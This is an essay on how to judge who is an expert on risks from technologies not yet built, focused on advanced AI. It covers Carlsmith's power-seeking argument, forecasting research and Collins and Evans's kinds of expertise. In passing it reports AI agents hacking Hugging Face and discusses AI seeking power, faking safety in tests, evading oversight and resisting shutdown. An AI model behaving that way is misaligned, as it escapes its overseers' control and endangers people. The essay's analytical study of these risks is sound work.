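# Who counts as an expert on risks from technologies that do not exist yet

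## Why it is hard to be an expert on something not yet built

Experts on the dangers of a technology have usually had direct experience of it. Crash investigators have examined wrecked aircraft, and toxicologists have measured what a chemical does to living tissue. Nobody can have that kind of experience with a technology that has not been built, yet governments, companies and private citizens have to decide whose warnings and reassurances about it to believe. Philosophers, psychologists, sociologists of science and historians have each worked on parts of this problem. Much of the current debate is about advanced AI, meaning systems far more capable than those now in use, up to systems that surpass people at nearly all mental work.

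American senators faced this problem in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues of both parties to a private briefing on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. The listed speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks (Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). After the meeting on 16 September, Hinton said that perhaps a year remained to set limits (Fourlis, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, 2026). A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence (broadly, AI that outdoes the best humans at everything) and create a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). In an interview published on 1 October, Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about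 human extinction*, 2026). Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio, who, like Hinton, is deeply concerned.

A senator deciding whether to back the bill cannot take both men at their word, and the companies have no figure to offer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not quantify the worst-case risk at a New York City hearing, which Stan (2026) covered in early October in *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'*.

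### Evidence, skills and standing

The prize cannot show which of the two is the expert, since both hold it. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne offers a more useful test in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018). He treats a field as a set of questions, which may be much narrower than an academic discipline. A person is an expert in a field at a given time only if they have enough relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. An expert answers from the evidence, while a layperson can also reach good answers by trusting an expert. Experts do not need to have every answer, and part of their competence is recognizing which questions are still open. Two experts can meet this standard and still disagree.

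On this definition, the Turing Award is good evidence that Hinton and LeCun knew how to make neural networks learn. It does not establish whether either man has closely studied two other questions, whether people could keep control of a system more capable than themselves and how soon anyone might build one.

Ballantyne separates expertise in this sense from credentials and social standing, and people arguing about AI often confuse them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that employees of both companies believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, the machine-learning pioneer Michael Jordan dismissed the young people at such companies, partly because, he said, many come from philosophy or the humanities and "aren't really engineers".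 He may have a point about skill, since someone who has never brought a product into use may misjudge how engineered systems fail. But Jordan would have to say which question needs that skill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who also rejects the extinction warning, handled Coxon better. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepted that about three years inside the two companies qualified Coxon to testify about what people there think, but held that other parts of the warning lay outside Coxon's expertise.

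Someone can meet Ballantyne's standard, which requires having the available evidence and the skill to interpret it, and still be wrong. Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, yet many of his views were mistaken. When the evidence is incomplete or misleading, even an expert who interprets it faultlessly can reach a false conclusion. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, set a stricter standard. They require superior performance that the expert can reproduce, and warn against relying on reputation. In chess or surgery, the two standards will mostly identify the same people. They give different results for an unbuilt technology because there has been no performance to reproduce. Under the stricter standard, nobody is an expert on the dangers of superintelligence. Someone who has gathered the available evidence and can interpret it could still qualify under Ballantyne's,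 although for some questions the responsible answer may be that nobody knows.

### How people acquire reliable intuition

Experts often judge well without being able to explain how, and an official may be tempted to trust a distinguished scientist's intuition. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein studied when such trust makes sense in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuition, and Klein studying its successes. They expected to disagree, but both came to see skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up information from memory that supplies the answer. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for instance, could pick out infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first describe how they did it, but researchers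 who took them through particular incidents found a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Recognition of this kind requires an environment regular enough for cues to go with outcomes. It also requires a chance to learn the connection through long practice and prompt, clear feedback on whether a judgement was right. Chess offers both, and masters put in something like 10,000 hours learning to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight. An environment can be regular and still uncertain, as in poker, where good bets improve a player's chances even though any single bet may lose.

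Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. Because he did not wash his hands, he gave patients the disease he was checking for, and his hunches came true.

In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau noticed that researchers who found experts wanting had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, while those who found them impressive had studied fields such as physics. He proposed that competence depends on the characteristics of the task, which earlier research had neglected, as well as on the expert's knowledge, psychological traits, cognitive skills and decision strategies. According to Kahneman and Klein, his list of good performers includes astronomers, test pilots, livestock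 judges and grain inspectors, and his list of poor ones includes stockbrokers, court judges, psychiatrists and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists because they are skilled at some parts of their work and unskilled at others. An auditor may be excellent at checking accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal among professionals.

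How well experts forecast depends heavily on the task. Weather forecasters make the same kinds of forecast repeatedly and soon learn how each turned out. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that their temperature and precipitation forecasts were highly accurate, and that accuracy differed far more between tasks than between forecasters. Their hail forecasts are less accurate. In a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think the specialists failed because the political environment is too complex for anyone to forecast at long range. Tetlock's comparison can't establish that claim by itself, but researchers have since collected forecasting records that help test it.

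Kahneman and Klein conclude that people cannot feel the difference between a trained intuition and an untrained one. Confidence often reflects how consistent a person's information is, and poor information can be very consistent. Specialists are especially prone to overconfidence when they get good feedback on their short-term judgements but only delayed, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term ones. A senator therefore learns little from how alarmed Hinton is or how relaxed LeCun is.

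### Intuition and mechanism before the thing exists

With an unbuilt technology, nobody has had the opportunity to learn by practising and being corrected by results. It is harder to say whether the environment is regular, since the technology may behave very predictably once it exists. Experience with similar cases helps only up to a point. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports had lost their heat shielding. The crews had plenty of experience with fires, but not with fires in buildings damaged in that way.

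In June 2023, LeCun likened worrying about the safety of human-level AI to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, when neither had been invented yet (Fortune, 2023). Turbojets went on to become extremely reliable, which he took as reassuring. But although we now know how turbojets turned out, an engineer who felt certain in 1930 that they would be safe had no better-trained intuition than one who felt certain they would blow up.

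Still, some people in 1930 did know something about turbojets. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on one that January, seven years before his first engine ran. He reasoned from what engineers already understood about compressors, combustion and turbines, which did not require practice with the finished machine. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann illustrates the difference between such reasoning and trained skill. He recalls a test in which physics students ran across a basketball court and tried to drop a ball so that it would bounce on a marked spot. Many let go directly above the spot, so the ball carried on forward and missed. The students knew the law of inertia but lacked the trained skill of basketball players, who hardly need the law. Nobody can have that kind of skill with a technology that does not exist, but people can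 still reason from known laws, provided that those laws apply to the new case.

That proviso matters a great deal, because a real mechanism may not carry over, or a stronger one may override it. The students went wrong even with a law they knew well. But other people can dispute the premises of an argument from mechanism, whereas a feeling that things will turn out well or badly has no premises to dispute. LeCun made such an argument in the same 2023 talk when he said that AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch. A critic can ask whether the operators would notice the danger in time to use the switch, or whether the system could by then be running somewhere else.

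### Nordmann's objection

Nordmann draws a more radical conclusion. He agrees that it is good to prepare for new technologies, but he thinks we cannot know the future and do not need to in order to prepare.

Nordmann's case rests on two senses of "the future". The first is a continuation of the world we know. Firefighters train for an aircraft hitting a nuclear power plant because versions of such accidents have happened before, and projections of rising sea levels extend a trend that people can measure today. The second is a world transformed by some breakthrough, such as a society in which machines read minds. To foresee that society's privacy problems, we would need to know about discoveries that nobody has made, and about people whose values had changed through living with the results. Nordmann considers the attempt incoherent, and also paternalistic, since we would be judging those people's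 lives by our own standards. He argues that it can also distract policy makers, as when those who expected the newest science to decide the future energy mix failed to notice the spread of fracking, an old idea. He would rather have them judge whether today's research programmes aim at something desirable, keep institutions adaptable, and track consequences as they become visible.

A senator could partly follow this advice, because the ambition to build superintelligence already exists, and a legislature can reject it as undesirable without forecasting anything.

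A decision taken now assumes some view of the future, even if nobody states it. The bill provides for prison terms of up to 20 years, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Such a penalty is hard to defend unless somebody could build superintelligence and it could do enormous damage. Those who vote against the bill usually assume that the danger is remote or that lesser controls will be enough. Nordmann answers the demand to "consider the consequences" by arguing that we can weigh only consequences familiar from the world we know, and must otherwise take precautions and keep watch. This works well when harm builds up slowly and people can still change course, but badly if the first unmistakable sign comes too late. Scientists disagree about whether that could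 happen. Hinton's remark about a year implies that the chance to act will pass. LeCun, speaking in Seoul on 12 October, said that AI will advance gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Anyone who settles for keeping watch is assuming, knowingly or not, that LeCun is right about this.

Nordmann's argument still holds against detailed pictures of life after superintelligence. It also suggests a good question for the senator to ask any witness: which parts of the claim extend something people can observe now, and which depend on a breakthrough?

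### What does not exist yet in AI

In late 2026 the answer for AI is mixed, because capable systems exist but the systems that people fear most do not. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Independent researchers investigated the incident, and one of them, Ajeya Cotra, was due to speak at the Senate briefing alongside Hinton. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that about a thousand agents took part. He also stated that AI writes almost all the code at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Researchers can examine systems like these, rerun them under changed conditions and quickly check predictions about them. The conditions for trained intuition can therefore hold for at least some questions about existing AI.

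Companies are still trying to build superintelligence, which Kokotajlo defines as AI that is better than the best humans at everything while also being faster and cheaper. He says they plan to do it by automating AI research. He said it is unclear when that automation might happen, and his personal guess was about a 50% chance by the end of 2028. He expects it to bring swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the swarm that attacked Hugging Face, and to reduce humans to something like a board of directors that relies on AI-written explanations of what is going on.

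LeCun and Kokotajlo read the July incident very differently. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did what their operators had asked, inside "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them), and that such incidents are "totally preventable". Investigators can check much of this against the logs and the design of the sandboxes. Kokotajlo worries about what happens at a far larger scale, when people no longer follow the work, and investigators cannot settle that from the logs of one incident. A person may be an expert on the first matter and have little to go on for the second, which is another case of fractionated expertise. The boundary between the two moves, because with each new generation of systems researchers can test some questions that were previously speculative. In 2023, for example, nobody could have studied a thousand agents breaking into a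 company.

Anyone weighing a claim about advanced AI can first split it into separate questions and match each to a field. They can then check what kind of expertise the speaker has, whether the speaker has gone beyond it, and whether an intuition borrowed from another field applies to AI. After that, they can look at the evidence on whether the study of AI risk has produced its own experts, at forecasting records, and at surveys of AI researchers. The last steps are to choose between experts who still disagree and to assemble a panel of them.

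## Splitting a risk claim into questions and matching each to a field

Some questions take more than one field to answer. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions, and says they arise when the evidence, the skills needed to interpret it, or both come from several fields. His example is what caused the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, when most of the dinosaurs died out. Palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all work on it. A palaeontologist can tell from fossils which species disappeared and when, but may be unable to judge whether a layer of rock came from an asteroid impact, or what an impact would have done to the oceans.

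Experts do not always notice that a question has become hybridized, meaning that answering it now takes evidence from more than one field. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers studied free will by analysing concepts and testing principles against thought experiments. Neuroscientists and psychologists have since produced evidence about conscious intention, and a philosopher who ignores it lacks some of the evidence on whether people are free.

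"Will advanced AI cause a catastrophe?" is a hybrid in all three ways. Investigators of the July break-in at Hugging Face could work from the logs alone, but they needed to understand both how intruders operate and how AI agents behave. Anyone predicting whether a company would release a system that had failed a safety test needs engineers' evidence about the test and economists' evidence about competition. Answering the whole question requires all of this, plus a view on how governments would react and what counts as a catastrophe.

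Ballantyne thinks that people who lack some of the necessary expertise should usually either acquire it or stop giving confident answers to the whole question. *On "Epistemic Trespassing" and Intellectual Modesty* points out that experts can also collaborate, for instance when infrastructure engineers and climatologists work out how to move America's electricity grids to renewables. They first have to decide which of them will answer each question.

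### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to divide up the AI question this way is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (April 2021). It sets out six premises that together imply an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He has a background in philosophy and worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk.

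His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's first probability | Fields that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
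| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Machine learning, computer engineering, economics |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Economics, business, military studies |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Machine learning, security, the study of organisations |
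| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Security, accident investigation, regulation |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Political science, military strategy, security, history |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Moral philosophy |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith called the figures unstable and subjective. When he tried high guesses for the premises, the result rose to about 40%. His central estimate moved between roughly 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

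In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, so readers cannot tell which estimates he had revised. In November 2025, as he left for a job at Anthropic, he wrote that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. This claim is broader than the 2021 one because it has no 2070 deadline and does not depend on the six premises.

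### Who could answer each premise in 2026

Carlsmith based his 65% estimate for premise 1 on his own forecast, his colleagues' investigations and expert opinion, and invited readers to substitute their own estimates. Much better evidence is now available. AI writes almost all the code at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as Kokotajlo told the Senate, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face acted against a real target. With more than four decades left until 2070, his estimate looks low. People who build and test the most capable models are the natural experts on this premise.

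Premise 2 is a question for economists and for people who know what customers and armies want. Carlsmith's main doubt was that collections of narrow, specialised tools might handle most tasks, leaving little reason to build systems that plan. Companies have since built and deployed agents, which removes much of that doubt. An expert on the market for agents can confirm this without having an opinion on whether agents are dangerous.

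Premise 3 is harder to assign because it combines two questions. Machine-learning researchers can study how difficult it is to stop a system seeking power, at least in the models that exist. But whether an unsafe system would still look attractive to deploy depends on executives, who face competitors, regulators and the threat of lawsuits. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many problems, unless a system successfully pretended to be safer than it was. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently, with a separate claim that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can check that claim on existing models, so it is easier to match to an expert than premise 3 as a whole.

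For premise 4, security researchers and accident investigators can study small cases. But no AI incident has come near a trillion dollars in damage, which Carlsmith reckons is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Experts also disagree about what the small cases show. If LeCun is right that the agents in July did what their operators had asked, the break-in was not an example of unintended power-seeking.

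Premise 5 has the least direct evidence. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). For that to change, AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Machine-learning and security researchers can track those abilities. But they have no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a trillion-dollar disaster, and Carlsmith's estimate depends heavily on that response.

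Carlsmith argued about this with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares predicted that even after COVID-19 governments would fail to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, and that they would likewise fail to act on a warning from AI. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to how societies reacted to the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Historians of nuclear regulation and pandemic policy know more about these cases than either man, but whether AI resembles either case is a separate question.

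No experiment could settle premise 6. Someone might accept that AI will take over and still believe that it would create a good future. Moral philosophers can show what that belief assumes, but they have no record of outcomes to check their answers against. Carlsmith admitted that he had not thought very much about this premise.

### What an expert on one premise can change

Suppose a machine-learning researcher persuades you to raise the probability of premise 3 from 40% to 80%. The total doubles, from about 5% to about 10%. Even if the researcher proved the premise, the total would reach only 13%, because the other five premises would still be uncertain. Being certain of premise 1 instead would raise the total from about 5% to just 8%.

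An expert can have a larger effect in the other direction by showing that one premise is false, which brings the product to zero and defeats this particular argument. Some risk would remain, because Carlsmith's total is a lower bound. He notes that people might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for cases like these.

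Splitting the claim also shows where people disagree. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) reports the probabilities that superforecasters, people picked for unusually accurate records on short-range forecasting questions, gave his premises when the company Good Judgment asked them. Their median answers were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which are higher than Carlsmith's for the first three premises and much lower for the last three. Premise 5 contributes most to the difference between the two totals, because his 40% is eight times their 5%. Replacing his figure for that premise alone with theirs reduces his total from 5% to 0.6%. Anyone choosing between the two estimates would therefore learn more from someone who studies how states handle crises than from another machine-learning researcher.

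### Narrower questions and conditional claims

An expert who recognises that a question is hybridized can retreat to a narrower one. In Ballantyne's example, a metaphysician stops saying whether people are free and says only whether freedom is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier causes fix every event. But this question may still be too broad. Experimental philosophers have gathered evidence about the intuitions behind the compatibility debate, and philosophers of science study what laws of nature are. The narrower question has therefore turned out to be hybridized too, and premise 3 has the same problem.

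Experts can also make conditional claims, of the form "if that other field is right about this, then the following is true". Ballantyne counts such claims as part of the speaker's own field, because the speaker does not have to know whether the "if" part is true. LeCun's argument about the off switch can be restated as the claim that switching the system off would work if the operators acted in time and the system had not spread elsewhere. An engineer can vouch for that conditional claim and leave others to judge whether its assumptions hold.

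Carlsmith's premises are already conditional. A political scientist can estimate premise 5 by supposing that AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage and asking what governments would do next, without forecasting whether the damage will occur. However, an audience may remember the answer and forget the supposition. The question may also require a second field, because the governments' response would depend on what the AI systems could do to prevent it, which a political scientist may not know.

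### When the steps depend on one another

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given that the first has happened. People often find this second probability hard to estimate because they have to imagine how much the first event would have changed their minds.

Suppose governments and companies are equally likely to be careful or careless. Premises 4 and 5 each have a 10% chance of coming true if governments and companies are careful and a 90% chance if they are careless, and in either case the two premises are independent. Someone who doesn't know which is the case will give each premise 50%, and may multiply the two to get 25%. The correct probability that both come true is 41%, because carelessness makes both likely. A trillion-dollar disaster would be strong evidence of carelessness, so after seeing one this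 person should raise their estimate for premise 5 from 50% to 82%.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares' institute, argues that people routinely make this mistake. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and multiplied them to get about 2%. After Trump passed four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of winning, while prediction markets implied 74%. Yudkowsky thinks Silver had failed to imagine how differently he would see Trump after four successes. Yudkowsky adds that people tend to choose moderate probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

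Soares made the same complaint about Carlsmith. Six steps at 50% each give 1.6%, and three give 12.5%, so he worried that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from the method. Even Soares' own rough figures gave 77% with three steps and 69% with six. Carlsmith had also got about 5% from a three-step version, but this is a weak check because he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent.

Leaving the claim whole is no safer, since that can hide how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith made this point in reply to Soares in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, using the example of a prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Anyone judging that prediction ought to split it up. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) Yudkowsky had also attacked,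 said he had used conditional probabilities throughout and wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy.

Experiments offer only limited help. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor reanalysed two published studies and found that splitting improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not on six others. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors in the parts. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, which cites Carlsmith's report as an example of the method, reaches the conclusion in its title. The complaint is therefore a good reason to examine Carlsmith's conditional estimates closely, but it does not show how wrong his total is or that Soares' is right.

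### Signs of a bad split

The answer depends on which side has to meet all the conditions. Soares suggested that humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Giving these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% produces only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without meeting all three. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland thought that asking how to avoid catastrophe, instead of how to reach a safe state, lowered estimates of risk. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that listing many alternative routes to disaster can inflate the total.

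Asking for a direct estimate of the conclusion is also useful. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that all six premises are true, although their median answers for the individual premises multiply to about 0.2%. Some of that gap may arise because the product of a group's medians need not equal the group's median estimate of the conclusion. When one person's direct estimate and product differ this much, that person has probably misjudged how the premises depend on one another.

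Splitting a risk claim into questions can also fail if the questions use vague terms. One superforecaster gave two different forecasts because "strategic awareness", Carlsmith's term for understanding what power would achieve, could mean two things. When a term is ambiguous like this, two experts who both say 40% may be answering different questions.

Finally, if a premise still needs most of the original fields, the reader has no single field to consult. Premise 3 would work better as two questions. Machine-learning and security researchers could estimate how often testing would miss a system that seeks power. People who study corporate decisions could estimate how often a company would release a system after a test had found a problem.

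## Finding out what kind of expertise a speaker has

Someone who has read forty papers on machine learning and someone who has trained a large model may both say they know about AI. Matching a question to a field does not tell a listener how much either person can add to the answer. To help with this, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans of Cardiff University classified kinds of expertise in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) and the book *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). They agreed that officials had sometimes been wrong to ignore people without credentials, but they thought other sociologists had become so keen to involve the public in technical decisions that they no longer had a way to decide who should be left out.

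### From slogans to doing the work

The lowest level in Collins and Evans's classification is beer-mat knowledge, which *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of their book, describes as enough to answer questions in a pub quiz. A person with beer-mat knowledge can repeat a fact but cannot use it. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reader's notes, gives the example of someone who knows how a bishop moves but cannot play chess. Similarly, a person may know that a chatbot predicts the next word without knowing what that implies for an agent that can run code.

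The next level is popular understanding, which comes from serious journalism and popular books and is adequate only where the science is settled. The level above that is primary source knowledge, which people get by reading research papers. All three levels require only a general education and some persistence.

The top two levels, interactional and contributory expertise, also require tacit knowledge, which is what members of a field know but do not write down. Newcomers absorb it by spending time with them. A person with interactional expertise is fluent in the field's language and reasoning but cannot do its work. A person with contributory expertise can do the work and add to it, and is normally fluent too.

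Collins discovered interactional expertise in himself. He had never studied physics beyond school, but had spent years among the physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space-time. Crease (2007) describes in *Experts* how Collins noticed over lunch one day that he was easily keeping up with their technical conversation. Collins then realized that many people in science depend on the same ability. Managers of large projects choose between technologies they have never worked on, and peer reviewers judge kinds of experiments they have never performed.

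Someone's level in this classification reflects how well they have mastered a field. Unlike Ballantyne's definition of an expert, it does not require their answers to be reliable or responsible. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, Collins (2016) says that a person can be an expert in astrology just as much as in astronomy. We therefore have to find out separately whether the field's answers are any good.

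### Why reading the papers is not enough

The physicist Joseph Weber caused a long controversy by claiming to have detected gravitational waves. In 1996 he published a paper linking those claimed detections to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists in the field about it and found that he was the only person who had read it. Weber's credibility had fallen so low that his colleagues ignored the paper. Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, says it looks to an outsider like a potential Nobel-prize-winning contribution. In 2015 Weber's paper still passed the automatic screening that a major physics archive applies to new submissions.

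Specialists decide what to ignore partly by judging one another. They consider who has worked with whom, who has been wrong before and how a laboratory is run, and they rarely publish any of this. A reader who knows only the papers will tend to give them equal weight.

That mistake can do great harm. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, read some scientific papers on the toxicity of the drug AZT and barred public hospitals and clinics from using it to stop mothers passing HIV to their babies. Mainstream scientists accepted that the drug worked, and only a few mavericks disagreed. In a study summarised on Cardiff University's *Publications* page, Martin Weinel classed Mbeki's expertise as primary source knowledge and concluded that it had led Mbeki to treat the mavericks as serious participants in the debate, with tragic consequences for tens of thousands of babies.

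Language models have made it easier to sound well read. For *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) gave customised versions of ChatGPT ten fringe papers on each of two physics topics, with instructions to treat the papers as authoritative. The answers were fluent and detailed, but two physicists mostly gave them zero or one out of ten, while they mostly gave ordinary ChatGPT seven or more. Newer models have since overtaken the one the team used, GPT-5.1, and might recognise more fringe work without help. But whoever configures such a system can still choose what it relies on, and a human speaker who has read an equally skewed selection of papers may sound just as convincing.

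With AI risk, it is harder to say whose judgement of the literature a newcomer should learn. Machine-learning researchers may ignore an argument that safety researchers consider central, and safety researchers may ignore an economist's model of automation. Someone who has learned what one group takes seriously may not know what the others take seriously.

### The imitation game

To test for interactional expertise, Collins and Evans adapted a parlour game that also inspired Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A judge who belongs to a group puts written questions to two hidden people, a fellow member and someone pretending to be one. If the judge cannot tell them apart, the pretender has probably learned how members talk and think about the subject.

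In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) tested whether people could pass as having a perceptual ability they lacked. Judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision, but they could identify people who falsely claimed to have perfect pitch. The researchers attributed this difference to contact, since colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives, whereas few of us spend much time with people who have perfect pitch. A later experiment fits this explanation, with blind people passing as sighted 86% of the time and sighted people passing as blind 13% of the time. All of these experiments had few participants.

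Collins then took the test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to him and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one was from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and the other two thought he was the physicist. Evans, who knew a lot about the subject but had not spent years among the physicists, took a similar test and failed. This comparison is the most direct evidence that spending time with specialists adds something to what a person can learn by studying their subject, although it involves only two people.

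The rules helped Collins. He and Evans acknowledge in *Expertise Revisited I* (2015) that they banned mathematical questions, left out personal ones and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. The *Physics World* reviewer doubted their claim that many physicists hardly need mathematics, and asked an experimental physicist in the field, who said mathematics was central to his work. The result therefore shows that an outsider can learn to discuss a science as its members do, but not that he could find a mistake in their calculations.

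In 2015, after several years of less contact with the field, Collins tried again with eight new questions. This time physicists from neighbouring fields and social scientists who knew his work also answered. Several groups marked the answers out of 32.

| Who answered | Average mark from gravitational-wave physicists | Average mark from social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
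| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three physicists from neighbouring fields | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 19 |

The physicists from neighbouring fields worked in the same department as the specialists and had heard their seminars, yet did little better than the social scientists. The last column should worry anyone who has to choose an adviser, because markers who did not know the subject gave everyone roughly the same score, with Collins's the highest.

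The retest also showed how interactional expertise goes out of date. One question was why engineers might build a detector underground. Collins thought the physicists had it wrong, but after many inquiries he found that his own explanation, which involved changes in air density caused by wind, was a decade out of date. Physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more.

### Expertise carried over from another field

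Some people bring useful experience to a field in which they have never done research. Collins and Gary Sanders described the directors of large scientific projects, who must make technical decisions that working scientists will respect, often in sciences new to them. They called the experience these directors bring "referred expertise".

The *Physics World* reviewer complained that the 2007 book left this idea undeveloped. He thought a physicist from another field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who could pass the imitation game, because the physicist has analysed data and made equipment work. The low marks that physicists from neighbouring fields got in 2015 count somewhat against his view, but the questions tested only knowledge of one specialty, and refereeing also takes general skills.

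*Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) later divided referred expertise into two kinds. Technical referred expertise is technical knowledge from one field applied in another, as when a particle physicist moves to gravitational-wave research. It works only if the newcomer also gains at least interactional expertise in the second field, because otherwise they cannot tell which parts of their knowledge still apply. Referred discrimination is skill in judging scientists, which an experienced manager can use in a new field without understanding that field in any depth. For example, the manager knows that people championing one approach will often insist that theirs is simple and ready to use and that the alternatives will fail, and knows when to discount this.

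A person giving evidence about AI may have the second kind of expertise and believe they have the first. For example, someone who has run large engineering programmes may be very good at spotting an overconfident team but not know whether the team's safety test measures anything.

### How strict the standard should be

Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, argued that Collins and Evans had narrowed their idea of interactional expertise too much. In 2002, Collins and Evans required only enough expertise to "interact interestingly with participants and carry out a sociological analysis". Later work relied on the imitation game, which people pass by sounding like existing experts. Plaisance and Kennedy thought this test would exclude people whose different experience makes them useful.

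Plaisance and Kennedy's main example is the AIDS activists of the 1980s and 1990s, who learned the language of medical research by talking with researchers. The researchers believed they had to demonstrate a drug's safety before anyone could ethically prescribe it. The activists pointed out that patients with a fatal illness and no other treatment might reasonably accept the danger, and researchers changed how they ran trials. Plaisance and Kennedy doubt the activists would have passed an imitation game, partly because they were so critical of the medical establishment and partly because many did not speak like academics.

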